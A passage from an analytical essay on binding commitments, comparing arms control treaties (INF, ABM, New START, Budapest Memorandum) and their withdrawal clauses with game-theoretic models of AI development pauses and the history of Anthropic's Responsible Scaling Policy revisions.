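| **ABM** | 1972–2002 | Six months | The United States withdrew |
| **INF** | 1988–2019 | Six months | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| **New START** | 2011–2026 | Three months | Its term ran out |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can design inspections that expose fewer military secrets. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they couldn't accept the proposal themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. In later talks, the United States asked to monitor only one missile factory continuously,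 using a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman treat this as the change that made the treaty possible. Jervis gives more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev's liberalisation of the Soviet Union, which he thinks did more for arms control than technical ingenuity. The explanations overlap because Soviet political leaders overruled the army's opposition to inspections after concluding that the army was mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

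The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. They agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases, and kept watch outside one factory in each country. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, although the ban had no end date.

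In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and later claimed that the missile's range was just under the treaty's 500 km threshold. Over the next four years the United States complained, held meetings and sanctioned two Russian companies, while Russia, by the American account, deployed several battalions of the missile. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its own obligations. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

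If the accusation was correct, detection worked but the response came too late. Russia kept its missiles, and the Americans regained only the right to build their own. Iklé thought this kind of response would deter nobody.

### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against ballistic missiles. If one country can shoot down incoming missiles, its rival may fear losing the ability to retaliate, and so build more of them. The treaty therefore allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer argues that the Nixon administration wanted a competitive advantage as well as stability and disarmament. The treaty's limits were binding even if the administration had mixed motives for accepting them.

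The treaty survived a serious violation. In 1983 the Americans discovered the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied any breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Americans could safely keep arguing because a radar of that size was easy to see, took years to build, and would have been little use without a national network of interceptors.

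The treaty ended without any such violation. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001 because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and builders broke ground on an interceptor site in Alaska two days after that. The Senate had approved the treaty by the required two-thirds vote, but the president left it on his own authority, and a court dismissed a challenge by 32 members of Congress.

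Russia reacted mildly at first. It called the decision a mistake and declared itself free of another treaty, START II, which had never come into force. The drawback of withdrawing came long after Bush had made the decision. In 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

### New START

New START came into force in 2011. The Kyiv Independent lists its limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. Satellites can count silos and submarines but can't see how many warheads are on a missile. The parties therefore exchanged data twice a year and had the right to 18 on-site inspections annually, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

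Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the treaty's limits. Outsiders could no longer be sure that it did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

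New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026 because the parties had already used the one extension it allowed. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never answered the offer (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Hours after the treaty expired, Trump called for a new one instead (Sasipornkarn, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*, 2026). His administration wants any future deal to include China.

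For the first time in decades, no treaty limits the nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, the world's two largest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the two governments have reportedly agreed to keep talking, but both seem ready to deploy more weapons. An informal arrangement of the kind Schelling described in 1960 could still emerge, but it would be hard to sustain for warheads because neither side can count the other's.

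New START also shows how much the default matters. Leaving early would have required a government to give notice and explain itself, but the treaty would expire if nobody acted. A government could therefore lose the limits without deciding to abandon them, by not replying to an offer to keep them.

### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch systems. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons, and by June 1996 it had sent the last warheads to Russia.

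The Budapest Memorandum offered Ukraine "assurances", a word the American negotiators preferred to "guarantees" because they did not want to promise to fight. It obliged the signatories to consult if questions arose and to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked or threatened the country with nuclear weapons.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and invasion of the rest of Ukraine in 2022 were obvious violations of the Budapest Memorandum. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and eventually sent large quantities of arms, but the memorandum did not require them to, and Putin had no clear commitment to weigh in advance. Ukraine could not respond by keeping its warheads, because it had already handed them over. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, both sides destroyed their missiles over the same three years, so either could have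 stopped if the other did.

Ukraine may have had little choice, since it would have struggled to gain control of the weapons and would have faced isolation for keeping them. But the deal was poorly structured because it exchanged an irreversible concession for a promise about future conduct. An AI developer that published its main technical advantage in return for a rival's pledge of restraint would make the same kind of trade.

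### What a withdrawal clause commits a state to

The INF, ABM and New START treaties all let a party leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and each party judged this for itself. Governments have put similar clauses in most major arms control treaties since the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. One reason is that they can't predict technology. Schelling warned that a satellite welcomed as a source of early warning might, a year later, look like a targeting aid for a surprise attack. Another reason is that leaving is often the only way to punish cheating. If a treaty had no exit, an honest party would have to keep restraining itself while the other cheated, or break the law to respond.

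On one reading, these withdrawal clauses show that sovereign states cannot be bound. The ABM Treaty supports this view, because the United States left when it wanted to, though the other party had done nothing to justify it. The United States could leave easily, by sending a letter and waiting six months, just as the research director could easily edit the toxicity cap.

On the other reading, a state that agrees to a notice period is committing itself not to surprise its rival, though not to restrain itself for ever. Suppose the departing state needs *b* months to gain a decisive lead and its rival needs *r* months to respond. A notice period of *n* months is long enough if *n* + *b* is greater than *r*. If *b* were four and *r* were twelve, the notice would have to be longer than eight months. Missile defences take many years to build, so six months' notice added little to the time Russia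 already had.

Japan's departure from the Washington Naval Treaty, the interwar agreement on battleships, somewhat supports this second reading. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. Britain, the United States and France used the time to negotiate a new treaty, which let them build ships with larger guns if Japan stayed out. But Japan used the same two years to design the largest battleships ever built, and hid their true size from the Americans until well into the Second World War.

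A notice period for leaving a treaty protects a rival only if the departing state keeps to the rules until the period ends. The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty on the day it gave notice, so Russia got a warning but no further months of American restraint. Inspectors must also be able to check compliance, because a state that can cheat undetected has no reason to give notice.

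In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. American diplomats used those months to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. But nobody had put in writing that North Korea would have to give three months' notice again if it later decided to leave. In January 2003 it revived the old notice, claimed that only one day remained, and declared itself out the next day. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

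Drafters could fix that mistake with a sentence. The ABM problem, in which a party leaves although its rival has kept the deal, is harder to fix. A treaty could allow exit only after a breach, which would preserve the threat of retaliation. Someone would then have to decide whether a breach had occurred, and a nuclear power is unlikely to let anyone else do that. Two AI developers in the same country could leave the decision to a court or an arbitrator, but the United States and China would have much more trouble agreeing on one.

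## When an agreement to slow AI development would hold

The payoffs for developers A and B in the earlier tables were illustrative, and changing one of them turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Economists have built models that derive such payoffs from how fast developers advance, how fast safety research progresses, and how long cheating stays hidden.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. That month Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

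### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety research can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Only when the more capable firm is above the threshold can a disaster occur, and it can then strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

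A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Suppose both firms start with equal capability, exactly at the threshold. If they race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. If they both develop at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profit grows at only *g*(α − β), but they stay safe. Pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β).

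The risk from racing can rise as the firms get further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant risk that would give racing from the threshold the same value. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), joint restraint is impossible because a joint race is worth more than pacing. Either firm can get at least the value of a joint race by racing, since its rival can't go any faster.

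If α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *g* = 0.4, all per year, profit grows by 20 per cent a year in a race and 8 per cent with pacing. Restraint therefore requires an effective hazard of at least 0.12, or roughly an 11 per cent chance of disaster each year.

A firm considering cheating compares pacing with racing while its rival keeps pacing. Racing would speed up its own growth without the drag from a faster rival, for a gain of (1 − *g*)α, or 0.30 in the example. At an effective hazard of 0.30 or more, a firm gains nothing by cheating, even if its rival never finds out. Between 0.12 and 0.30, both firms prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but each would cheat if it could hide its progress for long enough.

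### How a hidden lead pays

A developer's internal systems are often ahead of anything it has released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag *L* between building a system and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn of the system only at deployment. During the lag, a cheat advances at speed 1 while its honest rival advances at *g*, so the cheat builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival then starts racing too, but because both firms now move at the same speed, the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster ends the market.

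For example, if the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.2 and firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, pacing for ever is worth 4.55 years of a firm's starting profit and racing together is worth 3.33.

| Time hidden | Lead at discovery | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 3.33 |
| **1 year** | 0.6 | 3.90 |
| **2 years** | 1.2 | 4.40 |
| **3 years** | 1.8 | 4.84 |

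Restraint is sustainable if progress stays hidden for no more than about 2.3 years, because a longer lag raises the payoff from cheating above 4.55. Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an independent evaluator working inside the company. A firm that does this gives up the chance to cheat, but its rival then has less reason to race.

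Firms may race even when the hazard is high. When progress is hidden, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race at every level of risk and every lag. If A and B are level and B will race regardless, A makes nobody safer by slowing down, because B's capability would still determine the risk. As in the assurance game, each firm will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

An agreement that would hold if the firms signed it early could fail if they sign it late. If the firms can see each other's progress but are already well above the safety threshold, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and the risk continues while they wait. With the numbers above, two firms that are level with each other would rather race than wait once they are more than about 0.52 above the threshold, which is roughly six months' progress at full speed.

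Faster safety research makes restraint easier. Raising *g* from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers one cutoff from 0.12 to 0.06 and the other from 0.30 to 0.15, because pacing then means giving up less growth. Restraint would also be easier if the firms cared about the harm a disaster does to other people, but the model includes only the firms' own lost profits.

The model assumes that both firms agree on the size of the hazard, but real developers don't. If A puts it at 0.10 and B at 0.25, A would rather both race than both slow down, and B's willingness to slow down won't change A's mind.

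### Why other models predict a race

*The Suicide Region*, a 2025 paper on the race to artificial general intelligence, concludes that developers can rush into the race even when they expect it to leave them worse off. It models the race as a contest to move first, in which a disaster hurts both developers whoever causes it. The risk of disaster therefore doesn't affect a developer's choice between moving first and letting the rival do so.

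Suppose that for two developers, A and B, deploying first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Any deployment carries a 60 per cent chance of a disaster worth −20 to each developer, so each has an expected loss of 12. If A is sure that B will deploy, A gets 10 − 12 = −2 by going first and 2 − 12 = −10 by waiting. A faces the same expected loss from disaster either way, so A deploys. B reasons the same way, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

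The result depends on A's belief that B will deploy anyway. If B would wait as long as A does, deploying is worth −2 to A and waiting is worth 0, so a moratorium is in A's selfish interest. This holds only while the danger is high. With a 30 per cent chance of disaster, deploying first is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so A would break a moratorium that B was keeping.

The optimistic and pessimistic models therefore differ more over whether one developer's restraint changes what the other does than over how bad a disaster would be. Fudenberg and Koh allow both possibilities, so racing and pacing can both be equilibria in their model. *The Suicide Region* proposes making developers privately liable for the damage. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys first doesn't cancel out, and in the example any penalty above 8 would make A prefer to wait even if B deployed.

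The economist Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) produces a race without assuming that restraint is futile. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each lab's research adds to a shared risk of catastrophe, so a lab that slows down makes all three safer but becomes less likely to win the market.

In the baseline, each lab spends half its computing power on capability research. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during that period. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent.

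Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to offset the cost of receiving the profits a month later. A lab deciding alone needs a reduction of about 0.083. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, which triples the requirement to 0.0075, and its fear of losing the market adds another 0.075.

Gan chose the strength of the contest for the market to make the labs spend half their computing power on research, so the 0.075 is not evidence of how competitive the real industry is. The 75 per cent risk from racing comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller benefit in absolute terms.

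If one lab alone slows to the speed the common rule would set, it achieves only 27 per cent of the rule's reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and it almost certainly gives up the market. When it slows, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and sticks to it, so nobody can punish a lab that breaks a pledge. A voluntary promise to follow the common rule therefore does not hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same promise can hold because each firm expects that if it cheats, its rival will notice and start racing. Which model fits better depends on how quickly real developers would discover that a rival had sped up, and on whether they could respond in time.

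Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. If every lab in the model has to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the labs also put more into research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4 per cent. A commitment on safety work can lose much of its effect if developers remain free to compete on speed.

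### A pause that gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers how long developers would have to respond to cheating. In Gan's scenario, two countries agree to pause together, with one six months behind the other. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader, which account for 81 per cent of its progress at first. There is less to pick up as the gap narrows, so if the follower secretly resumed development while the leader stayed paused, it would take 12 months to catch up, and the leader would have that long to respond.

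During the pause, neither country improves its AI, but both keep installing computer chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but research capacity doubles only every year, because extra computing power has diminishing returns. A follower that cheats in the second year of the pause starts with the same AI capability it had when the pause began but far more computing power, so it catches up faster.

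Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a secret breakout. In the illustrative payoffs, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. A secret breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it if the other doesn't respond, but if monitors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race.

A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 per cent, because its expected payoff is then at most 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which it would also get by keeping to the pause. If there is less time to catch a cheater, monitors have to work more intensively to have the same chance. But each country gains only 1.5 from a pause rather than a race, so it won't accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that.

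| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| **24** | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9 of the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, a length Gan calls the critical window. Nobody has cheated by then and the capability gap is the same as on the first day, but the countries no longer have a reason to continue the pause.

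The date when support ends is sensitive to the terms of the agreement. If both countries do the same amount of safety research during the pause and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, which under Gan's assumptions extends support to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to at least month 31.8. The model no longer applies after that because less time remains in the planned 36-month pause than a breakout would need. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, support ends at month 10.9.

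Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time to reach an agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. That is already shorter than the critical window on the first day, so the two countries could not reach an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring.

These dates are not estimates of how long a real agreement would last. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for how much governments value survival and control of AI, and the follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In one simulation, a leader that ignores the breakout and waits out the full 36 months still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first.

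The conclusion that the window shrinks is more robust than the dates, because it follows from the growth of computing power during the pause. Countries could remove this cause by also halting the installation of new chips, but they would then give up much more than capability research.

If a government cheats despite the deterrent, because it has miscalculated or cares only about winning, its breakout still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, this would cost more than 5, while the whole agreement is worth only 1.5 to each country.

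### A threat nobody would carry out

All this depends on the compliant country restarting when it catches another country cheating. In Gan's baseline it would, because restarting is worth 1 and waiting is worth only 0.6. But the baseline gives a race only a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 80 per cent in the underlying scenario for a race from the start of the pause.

At an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader's threat to restart is no longer credible. Restarting gives the leader an even share of control over powerful AI, which Gan values at 2, but only a 20 per cent chance of surviving. The expected benefit is therefore 0.4, which is less than the extra cost of development alone, 0.6, so the leader would rather keep waiting. The follower can work this out too, so the prospect of being caught wouldn't deter it from breaking the agreement, however good the monitoring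 was.

Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, but only after 6.1 months would the leader be willing to restart. By month 10.4, the shrinking window has made monitoring too expensive. In this version, the agreement therefore works for only about four months, and the two countries would need another way to get through the first six.

A lower risk doesn't solve the problem. If unrestrained development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible at once, but avoiding a race is worth less. Support then ends at month 0.1 at the baseline cost of monitoring, and halving that cost extends it only to month 5.3.

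High risk helps cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model but undermines it in Gan's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm gains only some extra profit from a lead and loses everything in a disaster. When the hazard is high enough, each firm keeps to the slower pace whatever its rival does, without any need for threats. In Gan's model, countries compete for control of the most powerful technology in the world. That prize can make a breakout attractive despite the danger, and the same danger makes the victim reluctant to respond. Anyone who uses these models to judge an agreement has to decide how much a temporary lead is worth.

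A government could try to make its threat credible by arranging for AI development to restart automatically once inspectors report a breach. This is also a commitment device, but it commits the government to a race it would rather avoid. A false report could then cause the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

### What one developer can promise

A developer whose rivals won't sign an agreement can still make promises about its own conduct. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a lab that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and never to fall more than 12 months behind schedule, so that a rival can't overtake it. The model represents the rival only through this deadline, and Gan assumes that the lab keeps both promises.

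Whether the lab can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In Gan's scenario, without any new safety knowledge, the final system's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the permitted delay adds 12, so the lab has 30 months.

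If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the same work takes 34.4 months and the lab must break one of its promises. It can keep both only if productivity is at least 57 per cent of the assumed level, since 17.2 ÷ 30 is about 0.57.

That minimum is generous, because a lab that spends everything on safety would never build the final system. Gan therefore describes a workable plan, in which the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The lab can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers get no service from the lab until development is finished.

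A lab cannot keep incompatible promises, however tightly it is bound to them. A specification that includes both a ceiling and a deadline therefore needs to state which takes priority if they conflict. A rival may overtake a lab that puts the ceiling first. If the deadline comes first, outsiders should treat the ceiling as a target rather than a binding limit.

The lab could instead promise to use a fixed share of its computing power for safety research. It can always keep that promise, and inspectors can check it more easily than they can measure the risk of catastrophe. But the promise doesn't set a limit on the danger, because the same share of computing power provides much less protection if safety research turns out to be unproductive.

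### What a lock would add

A lock that physically prevented a developer from training a system above an agreed limit, if engineers could build one, would add more in some of Fudenberg and Koh's cases than in others.

When the effective hazard is below 0.12, the two firms don't want a lock. At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.67 to each of them and pacing is worth 4.55, so they would refuse to install a lock and would agree to remove an existing one. The public might still be much better off with the lock, but someone outside the firms would have to control it, as with the five developers' safety test.

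At a hazard of 0.30 or more, neither firm would cheat on a rival that was pacing, so preventing cheating adds little. But both might still race if each expects the other to. A visible lock would prevent this, but inspections or even a believable announcement might do so with less effort, and would make the limit easier to correct if it turned out to be wrong.

The lock is most useful in intermediate cases. With a hazard of 0.2 and progress that stays hidden for three years, cheating is worth 4.84 and pacing is worth 4.55, so an agreement would fail and both firms would end up in a race worth 3.33. A lock that makes secret training impossible removes the option to cheat, so the firms can keep to the agreement. The agreement would also hold if an evaluator cut the hidden period to two years, or if cheating carried an enforceable penalty of more than about four months' profit.

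As in the prisoner's dilemma, binding only country A lets country B take advantage of it. In Gan's game between countries, B then gets 3.2 for certain, while A gets 0.6. If A were not bound, B would risk a race, which is worth only 1 to B. Binding A also removes its threat to race, which might have kept B in the agreement.

The same thing can happen when both countries adopt an unamendable rule but only one of them can break it. A law might bind a government that obeys its courts but not one that controls them. A pause that depends on the threat to restart therefore needs an escape clause, like the withdrawal clauses in arms control treaties. It could do without one only if neither country were able to break the rule.

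Such a lock wouldn't have to be unbreakable. At month 24 of Gan's pause, the response window is 5.74 months, but the agreement needs one of 6.89 months to hold. If breaking the lock took the follower an extra five weeks, and monitors could detect the attempt, the agreement would again be worth keeping.

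## What happened to AI developers' own commitments

AI developers have so far relied on published safety policies that they enforce themselves and can rewrite. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to stop scaling up its systems if its safety measures fell behind, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026.

Other companies copied the policy, so its history matters beyond Anthropic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

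### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI safety level set out the precautions required for a given degree of danger. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate unaided. Anthropic would need security good enough to make theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely before it trained such a model, and safeguards that experts had tried and failed to break before it released one.

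Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the precautions weren't ready. It also committed to testing for warning signs at least every three months and managing its finances so that it could afford to stop. It expected the level 3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints".

Anthropic also ruled out in advance an excuse it might later want to use. It measured a model's danger against a world with search engines and textbooks, and a footnote barred it from including other companies' language models in that baseline. A rival's release of a catastrophic model would therefore not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one too. Jessica's psychiatric directive similarly recorded the signs of her mania before she became manic.

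But Anthropic's board could change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The Trust could advise against a change but not veto it. The barrier to amendment, *a*, was therefore a board vote plus whatever harm the company would suffer from public anger. Anthropic did promise to publish each change before acting on it, so it couldn't avoid that anger by keeping quiet.

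Someone who read only Anthropic's public statements could easily have thought *a* was higher. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government proposals, the company described the pause commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

### How the policy loosened

After a year under its policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several small breaches, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. The October 2024 version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The reason is sensible and the delay probably did no harm, but an organisation that controls its own rule can easily respond to a violation by relaxing the rule.

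Anthropic made two more changes in the spring of 2025, for reasons given in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In March it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below, because it had found that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which would no longer require protection against theft by employees with privileged access to a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that misuse was more likely to come from outsiders who got around the safeguards on the public version. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied the level 3 standard.

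The company's reasoning may have been sincere despite the timing. But outsiders had no good way to tell whether it changed the standard to correct a mistake or for convenience, because the company wrote the standard, judged its own compliance, and decided when to change it.

The exception for competitors changed much more. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund describe how the policy's second version widened this to cover any developer, including an ordinary competitor, that had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent precautions.

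| | What would have to happen | What Anthropic might then do |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its rules, in consultation with governments |
| **2024** | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent precautions | Lower its own precautions and press the US government to regulate |
| **February 2026** | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals can show that their systems are safe | Delay its own systems until it can make a strong case for their safety |

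In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic listed the conditions under which it might give up restraint, but in 2026 it switched to listing those under which it promised to exercise restraint.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

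The company therefore split the old policy in two. It moved the most demanding precautions into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, adding that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing protections and promised to publish two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which are "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from the company's models and explains why the company is going ahead. If the explanation relies heavily on risks that rivals are already creating, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

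An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the pause commitment, which covers only models powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

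Suppose that two developers adopt this appendix and neither can yet show that its next systems are safe. If neither has a lead, neither has promised to delay, because neither faces a rival that has shown its systems to be safe. The appendix therefore does not prevent the bad outcome of the assurance game, in which both go ahead even though both would rather wait.

Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By version 3.4, in July, it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It had also allowed the Trust to approve its choice of external reviewers and to request reviews. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

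### The case against hard commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, later joined Anthropic, and led the work on version 3.0. He accepts that the company let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast", and thinks such binding was a mistake.

Karnofsky says the commitments were meant to get companies to work harder on safety and try out practices that governments could later require, never to bring about a voluntary pause. By that standard, Anthropic's level 3 rules partly succeeded. To stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to build filters, run them cheaply on every product, handle complaints from customers they blocked by mistake, and get outside partners to use them too. Karnofsky believes the many departments involved would not have cooperated without a written target, and the target worked because it was ambitious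 but achievable.

Staff understood the next level to require protection against hackers backed by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. He says the prospect distorted the company's plans and risk assessments, because staff had to work towards a standard that they couldn't meet and that he didn't think Anthropic should try to meet alone.

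He also thinks the policy's designers misjudged what evidence of danger would look like. They had imagined a line that a model would visibly cross, early enough to prevent harm but late enough to persuade governments to act. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped while the evidence was this unclear would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff, and that some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He adds that a leading developer is better placed to propose a truce than one that has dropped out.

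This applies Strotz's reason for keeping options open to a company. Karnofsky doesn't rule out a unilateral pause, and has written a private document about when one would be right. But he has little confidence that anyone can define those circumstances precisely enough to promise a pause. The document may help Anthropic plan, but it can't reassure a rival that hasn't read it.

### What people say they relied on

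In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic broke promises "that people relied upon", whatever the merits of the new policy. He bases this partly on what the company's employees used to say about the earlier policy. When a critic complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for AI safety researchers, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast.

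Hubinger has since said he was describing where the policy's lines were, and never claimed that they could not move. Karnofsky says he always expected drastic revisions, because nobody gets a new kind of policy right the first time. He suspects there is some truth in the complaints that people relied on the commitments, but has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and who acted on it.

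Mowshowitz also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who says the promise helped Anthropic dismiss its critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. The last would be the most serious if true, because an opportunity to regulate may not come back. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputes this last claim and says the aim was to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work.

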